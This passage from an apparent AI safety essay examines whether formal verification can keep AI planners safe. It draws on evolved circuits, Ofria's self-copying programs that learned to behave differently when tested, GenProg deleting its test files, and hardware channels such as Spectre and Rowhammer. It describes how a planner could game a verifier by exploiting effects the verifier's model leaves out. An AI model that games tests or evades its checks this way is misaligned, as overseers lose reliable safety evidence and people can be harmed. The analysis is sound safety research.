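Thompson's run on real hardware took two to three weeks, but Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel (2003), in *Intrinsic Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using a CMOS FPTA Chip*, scored the same number of circuits on their own chip in about half an hour. They had to apply the test inputs in random order because the search otherwise exploited regularities in the timing of the tests. Most of their circuits also worked on a second chip, so hardware scoring does not always produce a circuit that depends on the quirks of one device.

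The same thing happens with software when a search actually runs its candidates. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, which evolves repairs to faulty computer programs. In one experiment, the test compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and all the other candidates then received perfect scores. The people who wrote the test presumably hadn't considered that a candidate could change the files.

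Most plans take longer to test than a circuit does. If testing a heating plan takes a day, 250,000 trials in one flat would take almost 700 years, but a company that runs the planner in 250,000 flats could complete them in a day. If the company then updates the planner to favour whatever cut fuel bills the most, the search is scored by real results instead of a model's predictions, possibly without anyone having decided to make that change.

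### Mixtrinsic evolution

Stoica and colleagues wanted circuits that worked on the chip and that engineers could also analyse in simulation. Circuits evolved only on hardware often can't be analysed that way, and Thompson's and Layzell's couldn't. Stoica's group addressed this with mixtrinsic evolution, which scores candidates on the chip and in simulation.

In one version, the program scores each candidate in simulation and on the chip and takes the average. In the other, it picks simulation or the chip at random for each candidate in every generation, with equal probability. A circuit that works only on the chip may be tested there once, but the chance that it and its descendants go to the chip ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

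The group tested both versions on the AND gate, with five runs of each. The best six circuits in the final generation behaved similarly in simulation and on the chip. Stoica and colleagues argue that this kind of selection leaves only circuits that rely on hardware properties included in the model.

That conclusion seems slightly too strong. The score compares outputs, so a circuit could use a hidden effect on the chip and still work without it in the simulation. Averaging the two scores can also favor a circuit that does worse in simulation. A circuit that scores 100 on the chip and 60 in simulation averages 80, which beats one that scores 75 on both. Rating each circuit by the lower of its two scores would be stricter.

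The group also tried the reverse, using a score that rose with performance on the chip and fell with performance in simulation. Preliminary runs produced circuits that worked on the chip and failed in the simulator. Whether the same kind of search on the same chip produces circuits that also work in simulation therefore depends on how the circuits are scored.

A mixed score for a planner, combining results from the model and from the real world, would penalize plans that look good only because the model is wrong and plans that work only through a hidden effect. But getting the real-world half of the score requires someone to carry out unverified plans, which the guaranteed-safe proposal is meant to prevent. Trials in a safe test building might be acceptable, though they would reveal only the harms that someone measured there.

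### World models learned from real robots

Recent work in robotics falls between search in a model and search in the real world. Engineers record a real robot, train a world model on the recordings, and then improve the robot's policy (the rule that chooses its actions) inside that model. The policy gets no new feedback from the real world during this training, but the model can reflect any physics that affected the recordings, including effects that nobody specified.

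*World4RL* (2025) used 150 recordings per task from a robot arm, generated by human operators, an initial policy and random movements. It then refined the policy entirely on imagined runs. On six real tasks, the refined policy had a higher average success rate than the initial policy and another standard method. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent. *WorldSample* (2026) combined a world model with continued practice on the real robot and reached 82 per cent success across five tasks, compared with 56 per cent for an established method of learning on the real robot.

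Policies trained without real examples of the task have had more mixed results. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of 35 per cent after training on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. In *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), a robot using a policy transferred directly from simulation aligned a real wrench with a nut in 74 per cent of 31 trials with the object size used in training. In 15 trials with each of two new sizes, it succeeded 80 per cent and 33 per cent of the time. *World-Gymnast* (2026) found that training policies in a simulator called SIMPLER was less suitable for real use than training them in a learned world model.

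The robots and tasks differ too much to compare these percentages across studies. Together, the percentages are good evidence that a policy improved inside a model can work in the real world, and they are evidence against any claim that effects missing from the model usually ruin such a policy.

Success rates are much weaker evidence about safety, because they record only whether the robot did the task. An arm that slowly wore out a cable while doing the task would still count as successful. Success rates also don't show whether a policy relied on an effect missing from its model, or what caused its failures. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy can keep biases from its world model even after it stops using the model.

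### A planner that knows more than the verifier

Suppose a planner has learned from a large amount of real-world data, while its verifier uses a simpler model that people can audit. A million plans meet the safety specification in the verifier's model, and one hundred of them get a better real result from an effect that model leaves out. If the planner ranks plans by the verifier's model, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one of the hundred. If it ranks them by the results it predicts itself, and its predictions accurately reflect the missing effect, those hundred could rank highest. The verifier would approve the chosen plan in either case.

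In this example, the people and machines that produced the planner's training data have, in effect, already run the trials, though the planner itself has not tried any plans in the real world.

The planner could also evade the check without intending to. Suppose it learned to predict fuel use from the records of thousands of households. In some of these, closed vents let carbon monoxide build up, and the drowsy occupants opened their windows less often. Their flats used less fuel than the insulation alone would explain. The planner could learn this pattern and recommend closing the vents, even if it had no representation of carbon monoxide or the verifier.

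This differs from Delgrange's warehouse robot, whose world model wrongly predicted that a shortcut was safe. The heating planner's fuel forecasts would be correct, so comparing them with the bills would only increase people's confidence in the planner.

How often this would happen is conjecture. The effect has to appear in the data, the planner has to learn it, and using it has to help meet the planner's objective. Records of ordinary life mostly contain ordinary plans, so an effect that appears only under unusual conditions may be missing from them. None of the robot studies above paired a learned policy with a formal verifier that used a narrower model. The evolved circuits show that selection on real results can favour effects that experts have not identified, but they are not evidence that learning from existing records does the same.

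Training the verifier on the planner's data would let it cover more, but it might then miss the same things the planner misses. A separate model written by hand would be more independent but would cover less. Wang and colleagues note that a model used to evaluate another system provides stronger evidence when it has both properties, meaning that it is sufficiently independent of that system and covers the relevant conditions.

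The closest experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe took place entirely inside a computer. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs that compete to reproduce, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population stayed level for a while and then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

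Ofria then made the test inputs match those in the main environment. Some programs now randomly skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. If it passed, it could then copy itself faster in the main population.

These programs did not understand the test. They survived because passing depended on their behavior in one environment, while multiplying depended on their behavior in another. A planner would face similar pressure if its developers repeatedly retrained it to produce plans that both passed the verifier and did well in the world. A planner that only ranks plans by what it has learned would not face that pressure, so Ofria's result supports the worry about repeated retraining more than the worry about planners with broad knowledge.

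He eventually solved the problem by tracking copying speed through each family line and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because he could directly measure the copying speed he wanted to control.

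## Does varying the test conditions remove reliance on hidden physics?

A search that tests every candidate on one chip, in one room, can reward a design for relying on anything peculiar to that set-up. Testing each candidate under many conditions should discourage this, because a design that needs one chip's quirks will score badly on other chips. The testers don't have to know what the quirks are, so the method might work even for unidentified physical effects.

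### Heating, cooling and moving the tone discriminator

During Thompson's original run, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C. The final circuit worked perfectly over this 10-degree range but made errors outside it. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone, which should have stayed at 5 volts, dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled the chip to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped from 0 to 5 volts.

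Both errors came from a shift in the circuit's frequency limits. At 43 °C, 10 kHz was slightly too low for a steady high output, so the upper limit had more than doubled from 4.5 kHz. Thompson did not find this surprising, because the circuit's only time reference was its own components, whose electrical properties change with temperature.

The timer ran fast on the hot chip, which is a small clue to its unexplained mechanism. Logic gates usually slow down as they warm up, so a timer made of gate delays should have run slow. Leakage currents in silicon rise steeply with temperature, which fits the guess that the circuit measured pulses by a slow change in stored charge.

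Thompson also suspected that the circuit might fail on another chip, because no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. As a first check, he loaded the whole final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new region. Another 100 generations, or about seven hours of trials, restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the old region, its best circuit scored lower, but another member worked perfectly.

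The best circuit was therefore only slightly tuned to its position on the chip. It mostly worked in the new region before any further evolution, so whatever timed the pulses was presumably present in both regions. Working there did not mean that the circuit had stopped relying on unidentified physics. Moving it to a different chip of the same model also reduced its performance.

*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that the frequencies of oscillators evolved on programmable chips also depended on the temperature and on the individual piece of silicon. This sensitivity does not prove that a design model lacks a variable, and neither does the sensitivity of Layzell's oscillators to swapped transistors.

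### Testing on several chips at once

As a remedy, Thompson proposed varying the conditions during evolution. He would use about ten chips of the same model, from separate batches so that they differed as much as possible. Electric heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would vary within the permitted range. Each candidate's score would depend on how well it worked under all these conditions. The search would take no longer, because each candidate would run on all the chips at the same time. Thompson hoped to get a circuit that worked on any chip of that type, at any permitted temperature and voltage.

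He warned that success was not certain, because nobody can test every combination of conditions. Ten chips, ten temperatures and ten voltages make 1,000 combinations, and testing each chip at only one setting covers just ten of them. But he saw good reason to think a search could find general solutions more easily than specialised ones if the experimenter set it up well.

Thompson pursued the idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Whitley and colleagues, "Evolvatron" was his name for the apparatus that exposed candidates to controlled changes in their surroundings.

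Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes NASA engineers' different approach. An AND gate evolved for 27 °C gave a false response that grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C, so the engineers evolved another gate for 180 °C. To cover a wide range, they would evolve a set of circuits, each suited to a small part of it. This works only if somebody knows that temperature matters and measures it to select the right circuit. Thompson's method could also deal with differences between chips that nobody had measured.

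### A discriminator that a digital simulation reproduced

The clearest results come from Thompson and Layzell's *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). They evolved a new tone discriminator on four chips of the original Xilinx model, which differed in manufacturer, temperature, power supply and connection to the computer. The search also used a different region of each chip. *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (Silva, Floriano and Goldman, 2009) describes the experiment in detail.

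For T test tones, the score was:

score on one chip = (1/2T) × | (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − (sum of the 10 kHz readings) | − penalty

fitness = the lowest of the four scores

The penalty for flickering outputs depended on how many times, after the first, the output fell from high to low during each tone. Its weight was zero at the start of the search.

Each circuit was judged by its lowest score across the chips, so it could not make up for failure on one chip by doing better on the others. One version of mixtrinsic evolution used the average score instead.

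The final circuit worked on all four chips. It showed no unwanted changes of output in 24 hours, and it still worked at −50 °C. Its one weakness was that it took a few cycles of the input, rather than the ideal half cycle, to respond to a change of tone.

The simulation results are more relevant to a verifier. The original discriminator had never worked in the circuit simulator PSPICE, but the new one did. The simulation used only clean binary signals and a description of how they passed through each component, and its settings needed no fine tuning. It ran more than 60,000 times slower than the chip, so one second of operation took over 16 hours to simulate.

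Here, varied testing seems to have led the search back to a circuit that the design model could describe. Silva and colleagues still say that nobody fully understands the circuit's behaviour, but a verifier needs an accurate model of a circuit more than an intuitive explanation.

However, the experimenters had also supplied all the chips with a 6 MHz clock signal from a quartz crystal, which the original circuit did not have. The search could use or ignore the clock in each cell. The clock ticks 300 times while a 10 kHz wave is high and 3,000 times while a 1 kHz wave is high, and its frequency changes very little with temperature, so a circuit with access to it has much less need for an undocumented timer.

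The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the varied chips and how much from the clock. Running the search with the clock on a single chip, and again on four chips without it, would help separate the two effects. The varied conditions probably favored designs that used the clock, since designs that relied on one chip's delays for timing would have scored badly on the others.

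The simulator also identified one cell where a feedback signal could change too close to a clock tick. The digital model does not determine which value the cell stores in that case. So even this circuit did not follow all the usual design rules.

### Repetitions on modern chips

Whitley and colleagues measured how much modern chips of the same model differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, in which each cell in the central column of a Lattice iCE40 passes its signal to the next, and loaded it onto four chips at room temperature. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent between the fastest and the slowest.

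They then loaded the pulse oscillator they had evolved on one chip onto three others. It gave no measurable output on two of them. On the third, it gave a stronger signal at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz, which varied by 5 kHz in either direction.

Temperature had equally large effects on the original chip. Heating it to 62 °C raised the output frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output dropped to 0 volts. The circuit recovered when the chip cooled. After the chip was refrigerated at 7 °C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until the chip had almost returned to its normal temperature.

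The handmade oscillator worked despite the differences between chips because it needed only a signal travelling round a loop, at any speed. The evolved oscillator evidently needed more exact conditions. The search that produced it tested circuits on a single chip, so it did not penalise them for depending on that chip's particular properties.

Whitley and colleagues regard such dependence as potentially useful. They point out that a design method that ignores manufacturing imperfections misses any benefit a search could get from them. They cite Takahashi and colleagues, who used an evolutionary search to adjust the clock timing of individual chips after manufacture. An engineer who adjusts each chip separately does not need one design that works on all of them, but a safety test on one chip then provides little evidence about the next.

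The faster loading used to evolve the tone discriminator in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* would make Thompson's remedy quicker to repeat. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load each candidate. At 130 times that speed, loading would take about 27 milliseconds, so one computer could load a candidate onto ten chips in turn in about 0.27 seconds.

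### Effects that every test has in common

Varying real hardware avoids the limit that Bird and Layzell found in simulations, where someone has to specify every influence in advance. A chip from another batch differs in whatever ways the manufacturing process varied, and testers don't need to know all of those differences.

Each test exposes a design to a different value of the hidden state h. A design that passes every test can't depend on a feature of h that was missing from one of them, unless it has another way to do the task when that feature is missing. It can still depend on anything the tests had in common.

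Suppose a hidden effect is present in a fraction p of the places where people will use a design, and testers choose n of those places at random. The chance that every test includes the effect is pⁿ. With ten tests, this is about 0.1 per cent for an effect present in half the places, 35 per cent for one present in nine out of ten, and 90 per cent for one present in 99 out of 100. Varied testing is therefore much more likely to expose reliance on an effect that is often absent than on one that is nearly always present.

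Such reliance is often harmless, since every working circuit depends on physical effects that are always present. It becomes dangerous when an effect is common in testing but not in use. Testing ten chips on one bench varies the chip but not the laboratory. If Layzell had tested ten copies of his board side by side, they could all have picked up radio signals from the same computers, and a circuit that amplified those signals might have passed on every board.

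The measuring equipment is often the same in every test too. The circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* got good scores by oscillating at a multiple of the target frequency, which the scoring system recorded as the target frequency. This can happen when equipment samples the signal too rarely. At 100 samples a second, for example, a 110 Hz wave gives the same readings as a 10 Hz wave. Testing on more chips would not expose this error if they were all sampled at the same rate.

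It is even harder to test a planner under the conditions in which it will be used, because its actions change those conditions. Suppose a planner saves money by turning on electric heaters when power is cheapest. Trials in a hundred flats in different cities would cover many kinds of weather, wiring and occupant. But if every flat in one district later followed the plan, all the heaters would come on at once and might overload the local cables, a condition that none of the trials would have included.

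### Robust performance and side effects

Even tests that covered every condition of use would miss any harm that nobody measured, as the success rates in the robot studies do. Closing the air vents of a gas-heated flat saves fuel in almost any building, so this plan would do well in a thousand trials, even if its score were the lowest saving in any of them. A search that rewards reliable savings would select this plan over one that works only in certain buildings, even though the carbon monoxide would be as widespread as the savings.

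Robust performance therefore puts no limit on side effects. Testers can add a second quantity to the score, as Thompson and Layzell did when they penalised flickering outputs, but they have to think of it first. Trials in a thousand occupied flats might well reveal the carbon monoxide without a detector, but only by making people ill, and only harm that appears during the trial would be found this way. If closing the vents also trapped moisture that rotted the floor timbers over ten years, one winter of tests would probably miss it, however many flats were tested.

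## Can missing channels be found and added to a proof?

Once someone notices an effect missing from a model, engineers can add it and prove their result again. Computer security has a long record of such repairs. Hardware makers specify processors and memory chips in detail, some researchers prove theorems from those specifications, and others try to make the machines behave in unintended ways. Computer security should be a favourable case for guaranteed-safe AI, because people designed these machines and researchers can buy copies to test.

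### What seL4's proofs assume

The operating-system core seL4 controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. Its developers proved that the code does what a formal specification requires and that it keeps one program's secrets from another. The proofs cover the C code and, for some types of processor, the binary code that runs.

The seL4 developers also publish the assumptions behind their proofs, in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of code that start the system are correct, that devices able to overwrite the kernel do not misbehave, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts.

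Another assumption, which applies only to the proof about secrets, is that the hardware model includes every relevant channel through which information can flow. The developers comment, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem is still valid, but only for the channels in the model, which include values in memory that the kernel manages but not the time an operation takes.

Timing can leak information because a processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories that are much faster than the main one. When two programs take turns on a processor, each changes what the caches hold, and therefore how fast the other runs. One program could use this to pass a secret to the other without writing anything the other is allowed to read. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) point out in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* that seL4's original verification has no concept of time, so it cannot support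 any claim about timing channels.

The developers therefore knew about this gap, but they had to test real machines to learn how serious it was. In *The last mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) tested several defences against two timing channels on seL4, using 2,000 hours of observations. The defences had been highly effective on processors from a couple of generations earlier, but newer processors weakened them and introduced new channels.

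### Adding time to the proof

*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of defences of the same name for the seL4 kernel. The kernel gives each program its own part of the larger caches, and it resets the smaller caches and similar components whenever it switches programs. How long a reset takes can depend on what the previous program did, so the kernel then waits until a fixed time before starting the next one.

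A proof that these measures work seems to require an exact model of how long each instruction takes, which nobody outside the manufacturer has. Heiser and colleagues found a way round this. Let s be all the hardware state that affects a program's speed, and let the time taken by its next step be

t = T(s)

where T is a fixed but unknown function. If no other program can influence s, then no other program can influence t, whatever T is. The proof needs to know which state matters and how the kernel can divide or reset it, but not how that state affects speed.

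This is a good example of a proof that holds despite incomplete knowledge, but s still has to include everything that affects timing. Heiser and colleagues explicitly assume that it does. They also exclude leaks through power use, temperature, sound and electromagnetic emissions. Exploiting these leaks generally requires being near the machine, so excluding them is reasonable when the attacker is on the internet, but less reasonable when a planner controls sensors in the same building.

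Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, developed the idea into a machine-checked theorem. They could not know the exact order in which a processor accesses memory, so their model records the set of all addresses that the kernel might access while working for a program, and the proof covers every possible sequence of accesses within that set. If the set stays within the program's own part of memory, and the kernel and hardware carry out the switch correctly, no secret reaches any hardware state that another program can sense.

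The work on the proof also exposed a mistake in an earlier repair. Ge and colleagues had tried to put the caches into a known state by loading certain shared kernel data at every switch. Buckley and colleagues realised that the resulting state also depends on the rules the processor uses to choose which old data to discard, and manufacturers rarely publish those rules. They concluded that no series of ordinary memory accesses can reliably produce a known state unless the rules are known.

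Software alone could not close every channel. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors in the original tests had no instruction to reset some of the relevant components. Engineers at ETH Zurich and their collaborators therefore added one, called fence.t, to an open-source processor. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) reports that fence.t let the operating system close all five known channels in the test.

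The fence.t instruction resets every register that the processor's specification does not explicitly mention. Its engineers listed what had to survive a switch and erased the rest, so they did not need a list of leaky components. This design is encouraging because it can close a channel that nobody has identified, provided the channel depends on the contents of those registers.

The extended proof for seL4 itself is unfinished. seL4's existing proofs run to well over a million lines, and many parts relied on memory reads leaving the model's state unchanged. That was no longer true once the model recorded every access. In the talk *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), Sison counted more than 685 proofs that were broken under the original plan, even after the team had repaired others. According to a summary of the talk, a new approach has removed the main cause of the breakages,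 but the verification is ongoing. The work also stopped when a grant ran out and restarted in January 2025, according to *Time Protection*, the project page of the Trustworthy Systems research group.

### Spectre and the instruction-set model

Most programmers never think about caches. They rely on the instruction set, which specifies how each instruction changes the processor's main registers and memory. The same program can run on many different chips partly because the instruction set leaves out how a chip achieves its speed.

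Processors get some of their speed from speculative execution. When a processor reaches a choice between two paths and does not yet know which is correct, it guesses and continues. If the guess was wrong, it restores the registers and memory to what they would have been, so at the level the instruction set describes, the mistaken path never ran.

However, the processor does not undo every change to its caches. In *Spectre Attacks* (2018), Kocher, Horn and colleagues showed on real processors that the remaining traces can reveal secrets. In one test, they recovered the entire memory of a program they had written as a target.

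*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) splits a processor's full state into the part that the instruction set describes and the part that it leaves out, which correspond to m and h in the earlier notation. A processor can follow the instruction set perfectly in m while leaking a secret through h, so checking that every program gives the right answer would never reveal Spectre.

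Specialists in cryptography had already extended the instruction-set model once, to cover ordinary timing leaks. Their "constant-time" rules forbid letting a secret decide which path a program takes, which memory address it uses, or what values it gives to an instruction whose duration depends on them. But the extended model left out one way that processors create timing leaks. A program could obey all these rules on its correct path and still leak a secret on a path that the processor ran by mistake.

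### Contracts between hardware and software

The repair was to make the specification more explicit. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework for writing contracts that specify what information a processor may leak while it runs a program. Programmers then have to keep secrets out of that information, and hardware designers have to ensure that the processor leaks nothing else.

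Reineke illustrates this with a simple processor that takes 32 clock cycles to divide two numbers, unless the divisor is 0 or 1, when it takes one cycle. A contract that allows division to leak the divisor is sound, because the timing reveals nothing more. If the contract instead allows only the number being divided to leak, it is unsound, because dividing 0 by 42 takes longer than dividing 0 by 0.

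More generally, let L(m) be everything the contract says may leak from a run that starts in state m, and let A(m, h) be everything an attacker can observe. The processor satisfies the contract if, for any two starting states m₁ and m₂ and any h,

L(m₁) = L(m₂) implies A(m₁, h) = A(m₂, h)

If changing a program's secrets never changes L, it cannot change A either, so the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. A programmer can prove that the secrets don't affect L without knowing anything about the chip's caches or predictions.

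The guarantee depends on A as well as on the contract. An attacker who can measure only time may learn nothing from a processor that reveals much to someone measuring its power use. Reineke describes separate work on power contracts, which verified a small open-source processor against leaks through power use.

Proofs that a processor satisfies its contract so far cover only fairly simple designs. Commercial processors are too complex for current methods, and their makers keep the designs secret. Researchers therefore test finished chips by running a program on pairs of inputs that the contract treats as equivalent and looking for any difference an attacker could observe. These tests have found several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors and another vulnerability in an Arm chip. Hofmann and colleagues found three more vulnerabilities while studying how processors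 handle errors. They started with a simple model and refined it each time a test revealed a leak it did not predict.

Such a test can expose a leak whose mechanism nobody has thought of, which a proof based on the old contract could not do. But passing the tests does not prove that a contract is sound. Some programs can write contracts automatically and even prove them sound for simple processors, but the most precise of these programs choose from a list, written by people, of possible leaks. Reineke calls automating the creation of that list a challenge for future work.

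### Rowhammer

Programs also rely on a simple model of memory, in which a stored bit keeps its value until something writes a new one. In most computers, main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charge in nearby rows and change bits there, an effect known as Rowhammer.

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, produced such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers. The affected modules could pass ordinary tests because normal programs rarely access one row so intensively.

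Unlike Spectre, Rowhammer gives the program wrong data, because the hidden charge feeds back into m, as the soot does in the gas heater. It also breaks the rule that writing to one memory location leaves the others unchanged.

seL4's published assumptions cover this case only in general terms, by requiring the hardware to work as the model predicts. They give a cosmic ray as an example of something that could change memory and invalidate the proofs. But cosmic rays strike at random, while a program can cause Rowhammer errors through its own choice of memory accesses. A search that scored programs on real hardware could therefore favour ones that produce useful errors, as Thompson's search favoured circuits with a useful hidden timer.

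This difference also undermines error-correcting memory, a common repair that stores extra bits so it can fix a single wrong bit in a group. Suppose each of 64 bits has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of changing. The chance of at least one error is about 6 in 100 million, but the chance of two or more is only about 2 in 10¹⁵, so correcting single errors makes failures about 30 million times rarer. That calculation does not apply if one cause changes several bits in the same group.

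Manufacturers have also added circuits that detect heavy use of a row and restore the charge in its neighbours. Even so, *Phoenix* (2025), by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, reported errors in all 15 modules tested. The modules were all DDR5, a recent generation of computer memory, and all made by SK Hynix.

Graphics cards, which run most large AI models, use other types of memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) tested three NVIDIA cards, spending 30 hours on each section of memory it examined. It found eight changed bits on an A6000 and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. *GPUThor* (Lin and Qu, 2026) tested four NVIDIA models, including the A6000, and reported 500 to 23,500 times as many changed bits as earlier work on graphics cards. These included double and triple errors that error correction could not repair.

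This is the most worrying result in the record for anyone setting a disturbance bound from measurements. A bound that allowed for a hundred times as many errors as the earlier counts would still have been too low. The increase came from a better way of searching for an effect that researchers had known about for 12 years.

### Does the record support the method?

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can argue that these cases show the method working. Because seL4's developers had written down their assumptions, they could say that timing channels limited the proof about secrets but did not affect the proof of functional correctness. Spectre showed that the constant-time rules relied on a false description of processors, and researchers wrote a better description. They could still use the same general method to prove programs secure, although many of the tools have a particular contract built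 in and need changing when researchers find a new leak.

This argument works best when an assumption is specific. Rowhammer violates the assumption that hardware matches its model, but nobody reading that assumption would have known to examine neighbouring rows. An equally general assumption about a planner, such as "the world model includes every relevant effect", would also give engineers nothing definite to check before an accident, even though they could correctly blame it afterwards.

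Sceptics can reply that each repair came after someone had found the channel. Two years passed between the first papers on Spectre and the first formal contracts for speculative execution. Researchers were still defeating protections against Rowhammer more than a decade after Kim and colleagues' tests. Vulnerable machines remained in use in the meantime. Computer users can install an update or replace a chip, but a planner that released a dangerous virus might leave no chance to correct its world model.

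However, missing channels can be discovered without causing harm. Kocher and colleagues attacked a program written for the purpose, and the memory researchers ran their tests on equipment they controlled. If people can find the channels missing from a planner's model in harmless trials, repairing the model afterwards is good enough. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people will find the dangerous channels before the planner uses them.

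Researchers looking for missing channels in computer hardware can test the same model of chip that other people use, repeat an experiment millions of times, and restart the machine when it fails. Nobody can do this with a city's population or the Earth's atmosphere. A planner might also be better at searching for missing channels than the people checking it. On graphics cards, better human methods were enough to show that the first measurements were badly misleading.

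### Is the list of channels closing?

Whether missing channels can be found and added to a proof depends partly on what counts as a new channel. Many discoveries since 2018 are more examples of speculative leaks, and all the effects described here involve ordinary electricity and matter. The number of broad categories may therefore be growing slowly even if the number of individual vulnerabilities is growing fast. Slow growth in categories would help when one repair covers a whole category, as fence.t is meant to do.

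Statisticians have a rough way to estimate how much remains undiscovered, developed by I. J. Good from an idea of Alan Turing's. If each discovery is a random draw from a fixed population, then

chance that the next discovery is of a new kind ≈ (kinds found exactly once) / (total discoveries)

For example, if researchers had reported 50 leaks and five kinds had appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next leak would be of a new kind would be 10 per cent. But this estimate assumes a random search, and security researchers look for variations on recent successes. A long run of familiar leaks may therefore mean only that they are all searching for similar ones.

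The set of channels is not fixed either. Reineke notes that designers can introduce a new kind of leak in a future processor without violating the instruction set. Cock and colleagues had already found new channels on newer hardware running seL4. The record gives little reason to think that the list of known channels is nearly complete for commercial processors as a whole.

The prospects are better for a single, simple processor that never changes and has a public design. Researchers have proved for several small open-source processors that their timing reveals nothing beyond what a stated contract allows, which rules out undiscovered timing leaks within the digital design. These proofs start from a digital description of the chip, so they do not cover effects like Rowhammer, which depends on electric charge that the description leaves out.

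In all three cases, people learned what the models lacked, or how much it mattered, by experimenting on real machines. Proofs helped them check repairs. Buckley and colleagues found a flawed repair that way, but it was in a part of the system that their model already described.

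## Can a proof certify what a plan leaves unchanged?

A safety proof has to cover what a plan leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Before approving a heating plan that closes the air vents, a verifier must show that the plan warms the flat without unlocking the front door or spoiling the air. Logicians call a statement of what an action leaves unchanged a frame condition. Researchers took more than 20 years to find a compact way of writing frame conditions that gave the right conclusions. A frame condition can be false if the model omits a physical effect, such as closed vents spoiling the air.

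### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty in 1969, while trying to write rules about actions in formal logic for a computer to reason with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, a computer can prove from these rules that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because the rules don't exclude the possibility that moving an object also changes its colour.

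The obvious remedy is to add a frame axiom for each case, such as "moving an object does not change its colour". To prove that one person could telephone another, McCarthy and Hayes had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a description with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. If each of 100 actions changes two of 100 properties, the description must state 200 effects and 9,800 non-effects.

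A shorter method is to assume that every property persists unless there is evidence that it has changed. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. If we had concluded that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, that conclusion would stand even after we added that moving it into a pot of paint changes its colour. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. One approach was to prefer the account of events with the fewest exceptions to persistence.

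Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, found that this approach gave much weaker conclusions than they had intended. A revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), is about which facts are true after a series of events. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a living target. The target should die, and its death is then the only exception to persistence after the loading. In another account, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and the target survives. That account also has one exception, so the logic gives no reason to prefer the first.

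### Reiter's solution

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, avoids the difficulty by writing one formula for each property. A property holds after an action if the action makes it true, or if it held before and the action does not make it false. In symbols:

P(do(a, s)) ⟺ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ [P(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)]

Here s is a situation and do(a, s) is the situation after action a. The condition γ⁺ covers every way an action can make P true, and γ⁻ every way an action can make it false. The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". For the gun, the formulas are:

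Loaded after a ⟺ a = load, or (Loaded before and a ≠ shoot)

Alive after a ⟺ Alive before, and not (a = shoot and Loaded before)

Loading makes the first property true. Waiting is not shooting, so the gun is still loaded after the wait, and the account in which it unloads itself is impossible. The shot then makes the second property false. A description with 100 properties needs 100 of these formulas instead of 9,800 frame axioms.

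The formulas can do this because each is an "if and only if", which requires the listed causes of change to be the only ones. If a bystander removes the bullet during the wait, the proof that the target dies is still valid, but the target lives. Brachman and Levesque's (2005) lecture slides on representing knowledge list "no hidden exogenous actions, no unnamed events" among the formalism's limitations.

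The same assumption can produce a false safety certificate even when the dangerous variable is in the model. Suppose engineers include the property "the air is safe to breathe", and the only cause of harm they can think of is opening the gas valve without lighting the burner:

Safe after a ⟺ a = open windows, or (Safe before and a ≠ open valve unlit)

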